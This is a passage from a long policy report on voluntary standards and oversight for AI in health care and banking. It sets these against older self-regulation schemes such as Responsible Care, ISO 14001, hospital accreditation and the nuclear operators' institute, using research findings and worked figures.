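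The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22 per cent of cases. About three-quarters of all errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, so a benchmark that counted only dangerous statements would have missed most of them. The best models outperformed the generalist doctors the researchers tested by almost 10 percentage points on safety.

Safety scores correlated moderately with existing tests of AI and medical ability (0.61 to 0.64), so general ability accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in safety scores. By this measure the benchmark is less open to safetywashing than tests that mostly track capability, although a developer would still get some credit for a more capable model.

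The models date from 2025, so the ranking is no use to a hospital choosing a model now. The test also used written cases and general-purpose models, whereas a finished product may add its own instructions, have access to patients' records or show its advice to a doctor who corrects it. Any of these could raise or lower the risk.

University researchers are not entirely separate from the consortium. Stanford's health system helped found CHAI and pledged money to it. The benchmark differs from a CHAI certificate because vendors did not decide what counted as harm, and a model's poor results could be made public.

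### What the FDA reviews

The FDA requires developers of AI that counts as a medical device to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device, so long as the clinician can review the recommendation independently. It adds that administrative software, such as scheduling tools, generally falls outside the definition too.

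The exclusion makes sense if doctors check the recommendation. A doctor can compare a suggested drug dose with a published guideline, but has no simple way to check a risk score calculated from dozens of variables. Even when the FDA has reviewed a device before sale, that review can't show how the device will perform three years later at a different hospital.

The association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, therefore suggested that the FDA consider requiring manufacturers to monitor their AI devices after sale. The riskiest tools might need continuous surveillance, and others only periodic checks. It also argued that extra requirements on decision-support software could delay useful tools, and wanted any monitoring to place little burden on hospitals. Its members would benefit from a rule that moved the work to manufacturers, but only manufacturers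 could compare results from every hospital that uses a product.

### The end of federal AI disclosures

Another federal rule required disclosures about tools outside the FDA's reach. From January 2025, companies that wanted federal certification for their health record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it, such as a sepsis alert. These included who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

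*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog post on AI in hospitals, says that a rule the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) completed on 26 October 2026 ends both requirements from 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports that the rule eliminates these AI model cards. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the entire rule, so it can't be compared with the value of the AI disclosures alone.

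ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14 in the final rule, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back. But ONC kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures, even though a large majority of those who commented on that part opposed it.

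ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. At the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The low readership is a good argument against showing the cards to doctors at the bedside. But some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, who might read a card once, before signing a contract. The argument about the FDA doesn't hold for tools that the FDA doesn't review.

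ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also argues that fewer requirements will make it easier for new companies to enter the market, which applies the startups' complaint about CHAI to a public rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents established makers of record software, was also pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention the AI disclosures. Industry can influence public rules as well, but here anyone could read the proposal, object to it and see the government's reasons for going ahead.

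The change makes CHAI's voluntary model card more important but weakens the support for it, because a vendor that omits validation results from the card will no longer be breaking a condition of federal certification, unless some other rule applies. A hospital seeking the Joint Commission certificate may therefore need information that the vendor is free to withhold. The hospital can insist on disclosure in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital has little leverage over a large software company. Health insurers offer a discouraging precedent for disclosure. In a 16-state survey cited by the American Hospital Association, only 23 per cent of health plans told providers how and when they used AI.

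Government can also check AI as a customer. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians then approved about 58 per cent of the rest, bringing the total to 84 per cent. The 58 per cent isn't an error rate, because some of those requests may have been sensibly referred for human review. It does show how much depended on that review, which is particularly important because the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denied care.

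Medicare had the contractual power to demand corrections, which a consortium usually lacks, but it did not publicly disclose that it had used this power. The records came out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them.

Hospitals may soon have another source of evidence. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, began accepting reports of AI errors from health care providers in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). Pooled reports could reveal a fault that would look like a chance error at any single hospital. To compare products fairly, ECRI would also need to know how often hospitals use each one, since the most popular tool may generate the most reports even if it is the safest.

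## Finance: voluntary controls in a supervised industry

American bank supervisors can read a bank's internal records and order it to fix what they find, a power that neither CHAI nor EDSAFE has over its members. A voluntary AI standard is therefore more likely to be enforced in finance than in health care or education. The US Treasury released the sector's main standard, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, on 19 February 2026. Supervisors have asked banks many more questions about AI since then, but they have mostly written their own guides for this.

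### Who wrote the framework

The framework came out of a partnership between the industry and its regulators. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which represents the industry, has more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. A Treasury official chairs its public counterpart, a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies. The two groups credited the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, as a co-author, and the institute publishes the documents. The partnership produced six AI resources. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reported the release of the last four in March.

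Regulators who help write a standard can object to weak wording, but they may also find it awkward to criticise a bank that follows that standard. Their participation did not commit them to enforcing anything, and the Treasury partnership calls the framework "industry-led", according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*.

The framework was meant to promote AI adoption as well as safety. The U.S. Treasury said the new resources would support quicker and wider use of AI, and its chief AI officer, Paras Malik, said they would help institutions "move faster". A clear set of controls could serve both purposes, since a bank that knows what to check can approve a product sooner. But if many banks found the framework too demanding, it would not speed adoption.

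### The questionnaire and the 230 objectives

A bank starts by answering a questionnaire about itself. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), it compares its practices with written descriptions on six subjects, including the business impact of its AI, its use of outside suppliers and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place the whole organisation, not each product, in one of four stages of adoption.

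| Stage | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions or decisions |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks only, with no contact with customers and no sensitive data |
| Evolving | AI influences some outcomes but not critical business decisions |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, or the bank builds its own models |

A bank's stage determines how many of the 230 control objectives apply to it. An Initial bank has 21 and an Embedded bank has all of them. The full list has 81 objectives under Govern (35 per cent), 47 under Map, 59 under Measure (26 per cent) and 43 under Manage.

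This scaling spares small banks much unnecessary work. It also gives a bank a reason to understate its stage, since an Embedded bank that called itself Initial would avoid 209 objectives. The bank fills in the questionnaire itself, so an error would be discovered only if an auditor or examiner compared the answers with the systems in use.

A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls and four examples of good evidence for each objective. None of the 1,150 sample controls is compulsory. KPMG describes them as illustrations that may not satisfy a regulator or auditor, and advises banks to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it. The process ends with a list of gaps and a plan for closing them, rather than a pass or fail result.

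KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with it, including gap assessments. Its account of how the parts fit together is detailed and easy to check, but KPMG has a commercial interest in persuading banks that they need every part.

### A chatbot and a credit model

Suppose a bank buys a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Because the chatbot deals with customers, the bank no longer fits the Minimal stage and would probably count as Evolving. If the bank also uses its own model to approve or refuse loans, it belongs in the Embedded stage and all 230 objectives apply.

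KPMG prints one objective, GV-1.1.1, in full. It requires that the organisation "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" into its policies and operations, and includes "verifying ongoing compliance as requirements evolve". The table also lists four objectives that Illinois Lawyer Now summarises and a shutdown control that American Banker describes. Its second and third columns show how an assessor might apply them.

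| Objective | A document that might satisfy it | Evidence that could show failure |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.1.1: build legal requirements into policies and operations | A register of laws and the policies that reflect them | The chatbot misstates a customer's right to dispute a payment |
| Govern 1.2.3: develop an AI acceptable use policy | The policy | The bank has no policy |
| Govern 6.1.1: set up a process for evaluating and choosing AI suppliers | A completed supplier review | The bank bought the chatbot without a review |
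| Measure 2.10.1: examine privacy risks and document the results | A privacy assessment | The assessment omits data that the chatbot collects |
| Manage 3.1.5: monitor risks from third parties, including contract compliance | A log of contract reviews | The supplier broke a term and the bank missed it |
| Design a way to shut systems down | A written procedure | In a drill, the chatbot keeps answering customers |

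The acceptable use policy is the clearest case of an objective that a document alone can meet, since a bank whose employees ignore the policy has still developed one. The shutdown control, by contrast, can be tested directly, because an examiner could ask staff to switch off the chatbot and time how long it takes. Most of the other objectives fall in between, because a file would probably satisfy a hurried assessor, but a careful one could find evidence that contradicts it.

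The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects careful assessors and argues that a bank will struggle to defend itself if its answers are "in a policy binder rather than in a system log". A log is better evidence than a written policy that a control operates. It can show that the bank tested the chatbot every week, but not that the results were good enough, and none of the objectives in the table limits how many wrong answers customers may receive. FINOS, a consortium that develops open-source software for finance, complained to the international Financial Stability Board that letting each firm design its own controls leads to "non-comparable assurance". Two banks could meet the same objective after very different amounts of testing.

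The number of tests matters because a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Suppose it misstates an overdraft fee 2 per cent of the time. An employee who checks 10 answers will find at least one error with a probability of

1 − 0.98^10 = 18 per cent

With 100 answers, the probability rises to 87 per cent. The Cyber Risk Institute made the same point to the Financial Stability Board about variable answers, but concluded that oversight, monitoring and spot checks by experts should take priority over traditional testing. Monitoring is necessary, but a few spot checks would probably miss this fault.

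The credit model raises a different problem, because US law requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), from a non-profit research centre, covers how to produce those reasons and word them usefully. The Cyber Risk Institute told the Financial Stability Board that institutions may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a decision. It asked the board to put more weight on testing, monitoring, documentation and a model's track record. Testing is often better evidence of accuracy than an engineer's explanation. But an applicant refused because their file contains the wrong income needs to know that income was the reason, which the model's record with other people does not show.

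In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau weakened the law on lending discrimination by deciding that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate. Consumer Reports opposed the change, and its own standard for financial products still requires tests of outcomes. For example, if a model approved 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, the approval ratio would be 0.70, which would prompt the lender to look for a cause.

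An objective tied to "applicable laws" requires less when the law requires less. But Lowenstein Sandler also lists structured bias testing among the framework's controls. If a bank continued these tests because of the framework after federal law had stopped giving it a reason to, that would be an example of the framework constraining a bank. State law may still require the tests in some places, so a researcher would have to look at banks in states where it does not.

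### What examiners use

Law firms have predicted that supervisors will make the framework binding in practice. Lowenstein Sandler thinks examiners will use its objectives as "examination scaffolding", as they already do with the standards of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. But that council is made up of regulators, so those standards come from the examiners' own agencies. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) is more cautious, calling the framework "soft law" that is likely to come up in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations even if no regulator formally adopts it.

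For 15 years, examiners relied on guidance issued in 2011 about model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or harm customers because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Under the guidance, a bank should have someone other than a model's developers validate it. The validator would check whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a credit model predicted that 3 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank would have to explain the difference or rebuild the model. A supervisor could criticise a bank that skipped this work.

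On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

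The new guidance therefore covers the statistical credit model in the example but not the chatbot, which is built on a generative model. There is no penalty for ignoring the guidance. The change also made the industry framework outdated, because KPMG lists the 2011 guidance among the framework's references and the agencies withdrew that guidance eight weeks after the framework appeared.

Examiners can still ask about AI under their general powers. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that they had begun doing so during routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain growing AI risks. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*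 that examiners already had some of the tools they needed, even though federal guidance had not set rules.

Two groups of supervisors have gone further and written down what examiners should look for. The OCC (2026) produced a framework for judging banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in areas including credit decisions and customer service. Its 16 components include testing, human control, suppliers, performance monitoring and independent challenge, and it covers the chatbot that the April guidance left out. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, though most of the very largest are national banks, which the OCC supervises.

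No supervisor appears to have said it will examine banks against the 230 objectives. The new guides make such an announcement less likely, because an examiner with an official list has less need of the industry's. A bank might still use the industry framework to prepare for an official examination, since both cover many of the same subjects.

The framework can also become binding through a bank's own decisions. If the board adopts the objectives as internal policy, auditors can test whether staff follow them, and an examiner can ask the bank to explain any failure to do so. If the bank writes them into a contract with the chatbot's supplier, it can enforce them in court. Neither route requires a regulator to endorse the framework, but a cautious bank can avoid both by using it only for reference.

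Politicians disagree about how hard supervisors should press banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI from their guidance. Some in industry would like official recognition without a stronger duty. A Google-hosted paper on the earlier guidance asked regulators to accept industry standards as "presumptive evidence of compliance". A bank that met the 230 objectives could then expect to be presumed compliant, and ignoring them would leave a bank no worse off than before. The OCC's April bulletin grants no such presumption.

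### What FINRA expects of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American securities brokers. It is a private body that the industry pays for, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and it can fine or expel them. That makes it very different from a voluntary consortium.

Taft quotes FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which confirms that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report recommends "robust testing" for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and continued monitoring of what users ask and how the system responds, but it sets no pass mark. If a broker's chatbot gives a customer misleading information about an investment, FINRA can still act under its existing rules on communications, whether or not the broker had a good AI policy.

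### Missing adoption figures

There appears to be no published count of the institutions that use the AI framework. More than 100 institutions helped develop it, but they may not have put its controls in place. Even if all of them had, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the more than 8,000 banks and credit unions in the United States. The Cyber Risk Institute's older cybersecurity profile is a poor guide to the framework's adoption because estimates of the profile's use conflict.

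A count alone wouldn't show whether banks had improved their controls, because a bank could download the matrix, mark most of the objectives as complete and change nothing. Supervisors could detect this, but US law treats the findings of bank examinations as confidential, so they can't simply publish a list of banks whose controls failed. Supervision may therefore make the framework effective, but outsiders would have no way to know.

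### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. The next year it convened Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies, to turn the principles into methods firms could use. The consortium produced assessment methods and an open-source toolkit that calculates how a model's results differ between groups of customers. A bank could run its credit model through the toolkit and get a number, which is closer to a benchmark than most of the 230 American objectives are.

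Veritas published case studies of firms applying the methods to tasks such as credit scoring and marketing. The studies show that the methods are usable, but not whether lending in Singapore became fairer, because the firms volunteered and the studies had no comparison group.

MindForge, a later project that the authority also convened, covers generative AI and relies more on controls. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI assessments, counts 40 risks and 106 controls in it. One control calls for a central inventory of AI systems, with a risk classification and defined roles, much like the American framework. MindForge's main publications have been papers and handbooks on managing risk, which do not measure whether members' chatbots became safer.

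The authority has also inspected banks' practices itself. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), its paper on the review, sets out observations on inventories, data, validation, monitoring and suppliers' AI. The review was stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the authority chose what to ask. But the paper mainly describes good practice, and a customer could not use it to identify the bank with the weakest controls.

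The United Kingdom separates discussion from testing. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run a consortium with industry to discuss AI, but the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that members' views do not indicate future policy. The FCA also has a live testing scheme, in which firms try out AI systems under real conditions with support from the FCA and a technical partner, Advai. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

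Live testing could reveal faults that don't appear in documents, such as customers misunderstanding a chatbot's correct answer. The regulator also sees the evidence while the firm can still change the product. However, the announcement of the first group contained no results. Firms also apply to take part, so participants may be more careful than the rest of the market. A useful report on the scheme would include the number of systems that firms altered or abandoned because of the test results.

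### The payment card standard

Private rules in finance can carry heavy penalties. Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks founded a council in 2006 to maintain the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard for protecting card details. A shop that takes cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank is responsible for the shop's compliance under its own contract with the card networks. Large merchants need a yearly assessment, often by an outside assessor whom they choose and pay. Most small merchants complete a questionnaire.

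After the retailer Genesco found a breach in 2010, Visa took more than $13 million from Genesco's banks under these contracts. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa. A merchant that neglects the card security standard therefore has much more to lose than a bank that neglects the AI framework, even though no law made either standard compulsory nationwide.

Compliance has still been patchy. Verizon, which sells security assessments, reported how many of the organisations it examined met every requirement at an interim check, before they could fix faults for the yearly assessment.

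| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

Verizon's clients are not a random sample, and an organisation that missed one minor control counts the same as one that missed dozens. But the figures show that many companies let controls lapse between assessments, even though breaching the standard can bring contractual penalties. A bank that reviewed its chatbot once a year could expect the same problem.

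Some companies passed an assessment and then suffered a large breach. Target obtained its certificate in September 2013, and two months later intruders began stealing details of about 40 million cards. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed in 2008 before it discovered a breach affecting about 130 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and restored it in May after a new assessment.

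Defenders of the standard reply that a certificate shows compliance only at the time of the assessment. Verizon wrote in 2015 that its investigators had never found a breached company that was fully compliant when the breach occurred. That may mean the standard works when companies follow it, but investigators who know a breach occurred have good reason to keep searching until they find a broken rule, and with hundreds of detailed requirements to check, they will usually find one. A fair comparison would examine companies that had not been breached just as thoroughly.

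The comparison with AI has limits too. Card networks write security rules mainly for merchants and want them to be strict because theft damages confidence in cards, whereas the banks behind the AI framework are writing for themselves. Many card security requirements also have a definite answer, such as whether a company has changed a default password, while an assessor of a credit model has to decide how much error or inequality to accept.

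### Tests of AI on financial tasks

Outside researchers have tested AI on financial work, but the best-known tests mostly measure capability. In 2025 Vals AI, an evaluation company, released a benchmark of 537 questions like those financial analysts answer from company filings. The best model in the first round, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8 per cent right. Models have improved greatly since. A bank could reasonably use a newer score when choosing a research assistant, but the score would not measure whether the assistant leaks client data or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document.

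*Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen et al., 2025) makes this objection, arguing that tests of financial AI agents should prioritize risk over average performance. An agent that handles 99 of 100 payments correctly scores 99% for accuracy, but if it sends the other payment to a criminal, it may have lost its customer's savings.

In a study first released in 2024, researchers led from Lehigh University tested language models for racial bias in mortgage decisions. They gave the models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score while keeping the other details the same. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to avoid bias largely removed the gap in approvals. The experiment used general-purpose models rather than any lender's own system, so it can't show how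 common the problem is in actual lending. A lender could repeat the test on its own model before release, and an examiner could ask to see the result.

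## What earlier voluntary schemes did to members' behaviour

The AI schemes in education, health care and finance are too new for anyone to have measured whether they made members' products safer. Several older voluntary schemes have run for decades, and researchers have compared their members with similar organisations that did not join. Some members improved more than non-members, some did no better, and members of one scheme may have done worse.

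### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care scheme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

Responsible Care was closer to a control framework than to a benchmark. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and when the study came out, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

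King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, which owned 3,606 facilities, from 1987 to 1996. The scheme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, so the rest could serve as a comparison group. US law requires factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

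Firms that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were more likely to join. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points, while members' rose by only 1.7 points. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore

1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year

with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction even though firms outside the scheme were speeding up more.

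King and Lenox were more confident that the scheme had failed to speed up members' progress than that it had slowed their progress. They found no significant effect when they compared members' relative progress using a model that relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. If the scheme led campaigners and regulators to look harder at non-members, it may have reduced non-members' pollution, making members look worse by comparison.

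The selection effect was the main weakness. Firms that found pollution unusually hard to reduce might have joined for advice, and they would have improved slowly even without the scheme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Responsible Care costs Dow less to join, and joining would also make its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less, so any change there is more likely to come from the scheme. For firms with a single plant, they used other predictors of joining, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the scheme began.

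The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. An earlier draft had found no reduction on average and, in several versions of the model, a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in a plant's air pollution relative to the size of its workforce. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published version found an average benefit.

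Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method would mislead if trouble at one plant affected another other than through Responsible Care. If Dow learned a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the scheme would look better than it was, so this bias can't explain a finding that it did harm. But the scheme would look worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. They tested their assumptions statistically, but such tests can't rule out every such effect.

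### Accidents and compulsory certification

The same scheme seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again corrected for selection. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first figure.

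One plausible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion injures a company's own staff and destroys its equipment, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from toxic emissions. A company therefore has good reason to follow advice that prevents explosions, even if nobody checks.

King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care needed "informed outsiders" to judge members and impose penalties. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the scheme required every member to be certified by a third party.

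Third-party certification appears to have made little difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Companies may have made some changes before the 2005 deadline, which would shrink the measured effect. But certifiers examined management systems, and a plant can have a well-documented system without reducing its pollution.

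These results are a reason for caution about the Joint Commission's AI certificate and similar schemes. An outside assessor makes a certificate more trustworthy as evidence of how an organisation is managed, but may not change the outcome the public cares about.

### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, has a better record. Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as violating clean air rules.

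Certified facilities were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or almost a month a year. On that estimate, the certified facilities would have been in violation about 19 per cent of the time without certification.

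Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Adjusting makes sense because the facilities most likely to seek certification were those with middling compliance records and those that inspectors visited most often. But the model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that clean air law mostly regulates equipment and paperwork, not the amount a facility emits. They report that their results don't depend on this assumption, but accept that other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined may explain some of the benefit.

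*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which used data on thousands of American factories, also found that ISO 14001 led to improvement, but that the standard attracted companies whose environmental performance was already better. Responsible Care, by contrast, had attracted the dirtier firms.

ISO 14001 strongly encourages outside audits and requires certified facilities to have one every year, but Potoski and Prakash found no clear mechanism for punishing those that fell short. The managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said the audits discouraged deliberate shirking. The standard may also have helped facilities that broke rules out of ignorance, since it requires them to identify the causes of problems and plan corrections.

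In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 voluntary environmental programmes and found that those with more rigorous governance improved their members' environmental and financial performance more. The financial result matters to a consortium worried about losing members, because it suggests that strict rules can benefit members enough to cover their cost. Because "governance quality" covers several rules, the overall result doesn't show which one a consortium should adopt first.

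Even successful schemes have had limited effects. An earlier comparison in Resources (2007), a magazine on environmental economics, put the effects of the programmes it covered between zero and 28 per cent. The highest figure for an energy programme was 10 per cent. The 28 per cent came from the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 named chemicals by a third and then by half. The law required companies to report those releases, so anyone could check their progress.

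### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals can seek accreditation from a private body, most often the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman et al., 2018) used Medicare records to test whether patients did better at accredited hospitals than at those inspected by a state agency.

According to Healthcare Dive, the research covered about 4.2 million patients at 4,400 hospitals between 2014 and 2017. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063.

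| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The readmission figures come from Crist, who also reported that patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other private bodies.

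A gap of 0.4 percentage points in death rates would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, a worthwhile benefit if accreditation caused it. But the accredited hospitals probably had an advantage from the start. Ashish Jha, a co-author, said in Advisory Board (2018) that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation. He expected them to have better results and was worried that the difference was so small.

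This research suggests that private accreditors add little to what a public inspector achieves, at least for these outcomes. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, because state agencies inspected the comparison group.

Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. He counted 170 published studies with statistical analysis, of which 135 (79 per cent) favoured accreditation or certification. This count omits the size of the benefit and gives a small study of one department the same weight as a study of 4 million patients' records. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

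A broader review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how well they complied with accreditation standards and found fewer deaths where compliance was high. This suggests that the standards measure real differences between hospitals, but a well-run hospital might have had both good compliance and low mortality without an accreditor.

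### The nuclear operators' institute

The best example for defenders of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch operators at work and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore faces embarrassment and higher premiums long before anyone considers expulsion. Responsible Care had no such intermediate penalties in its early years, only private pressure and a threat of expulsion that it never carried out.

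INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book judged INPO highly successful, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

It also helped that there were few operators and that government regulation reduced competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. An accident at one plant could lead to new restrictions on all of them. Peers who inspected a rival's plant therefore had a strong reason to report its problems.

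Nobody can say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem in concentrated industries, where nearly every firm adopts a scheme at the same time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. If serious faults at nuclear plants had halved over the next decade, any of the inspections, the insurance premiums and the new rules could have been the cause.

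Confidential grades may encourage plant staff to speak openly to inspectors, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades fairly. If an AI consortium copied the secrecy but not the roles of the insurer and the regulator, its members would not face the penalties that nuclear plants face for a bad grade.

### What AI companies promised the White House

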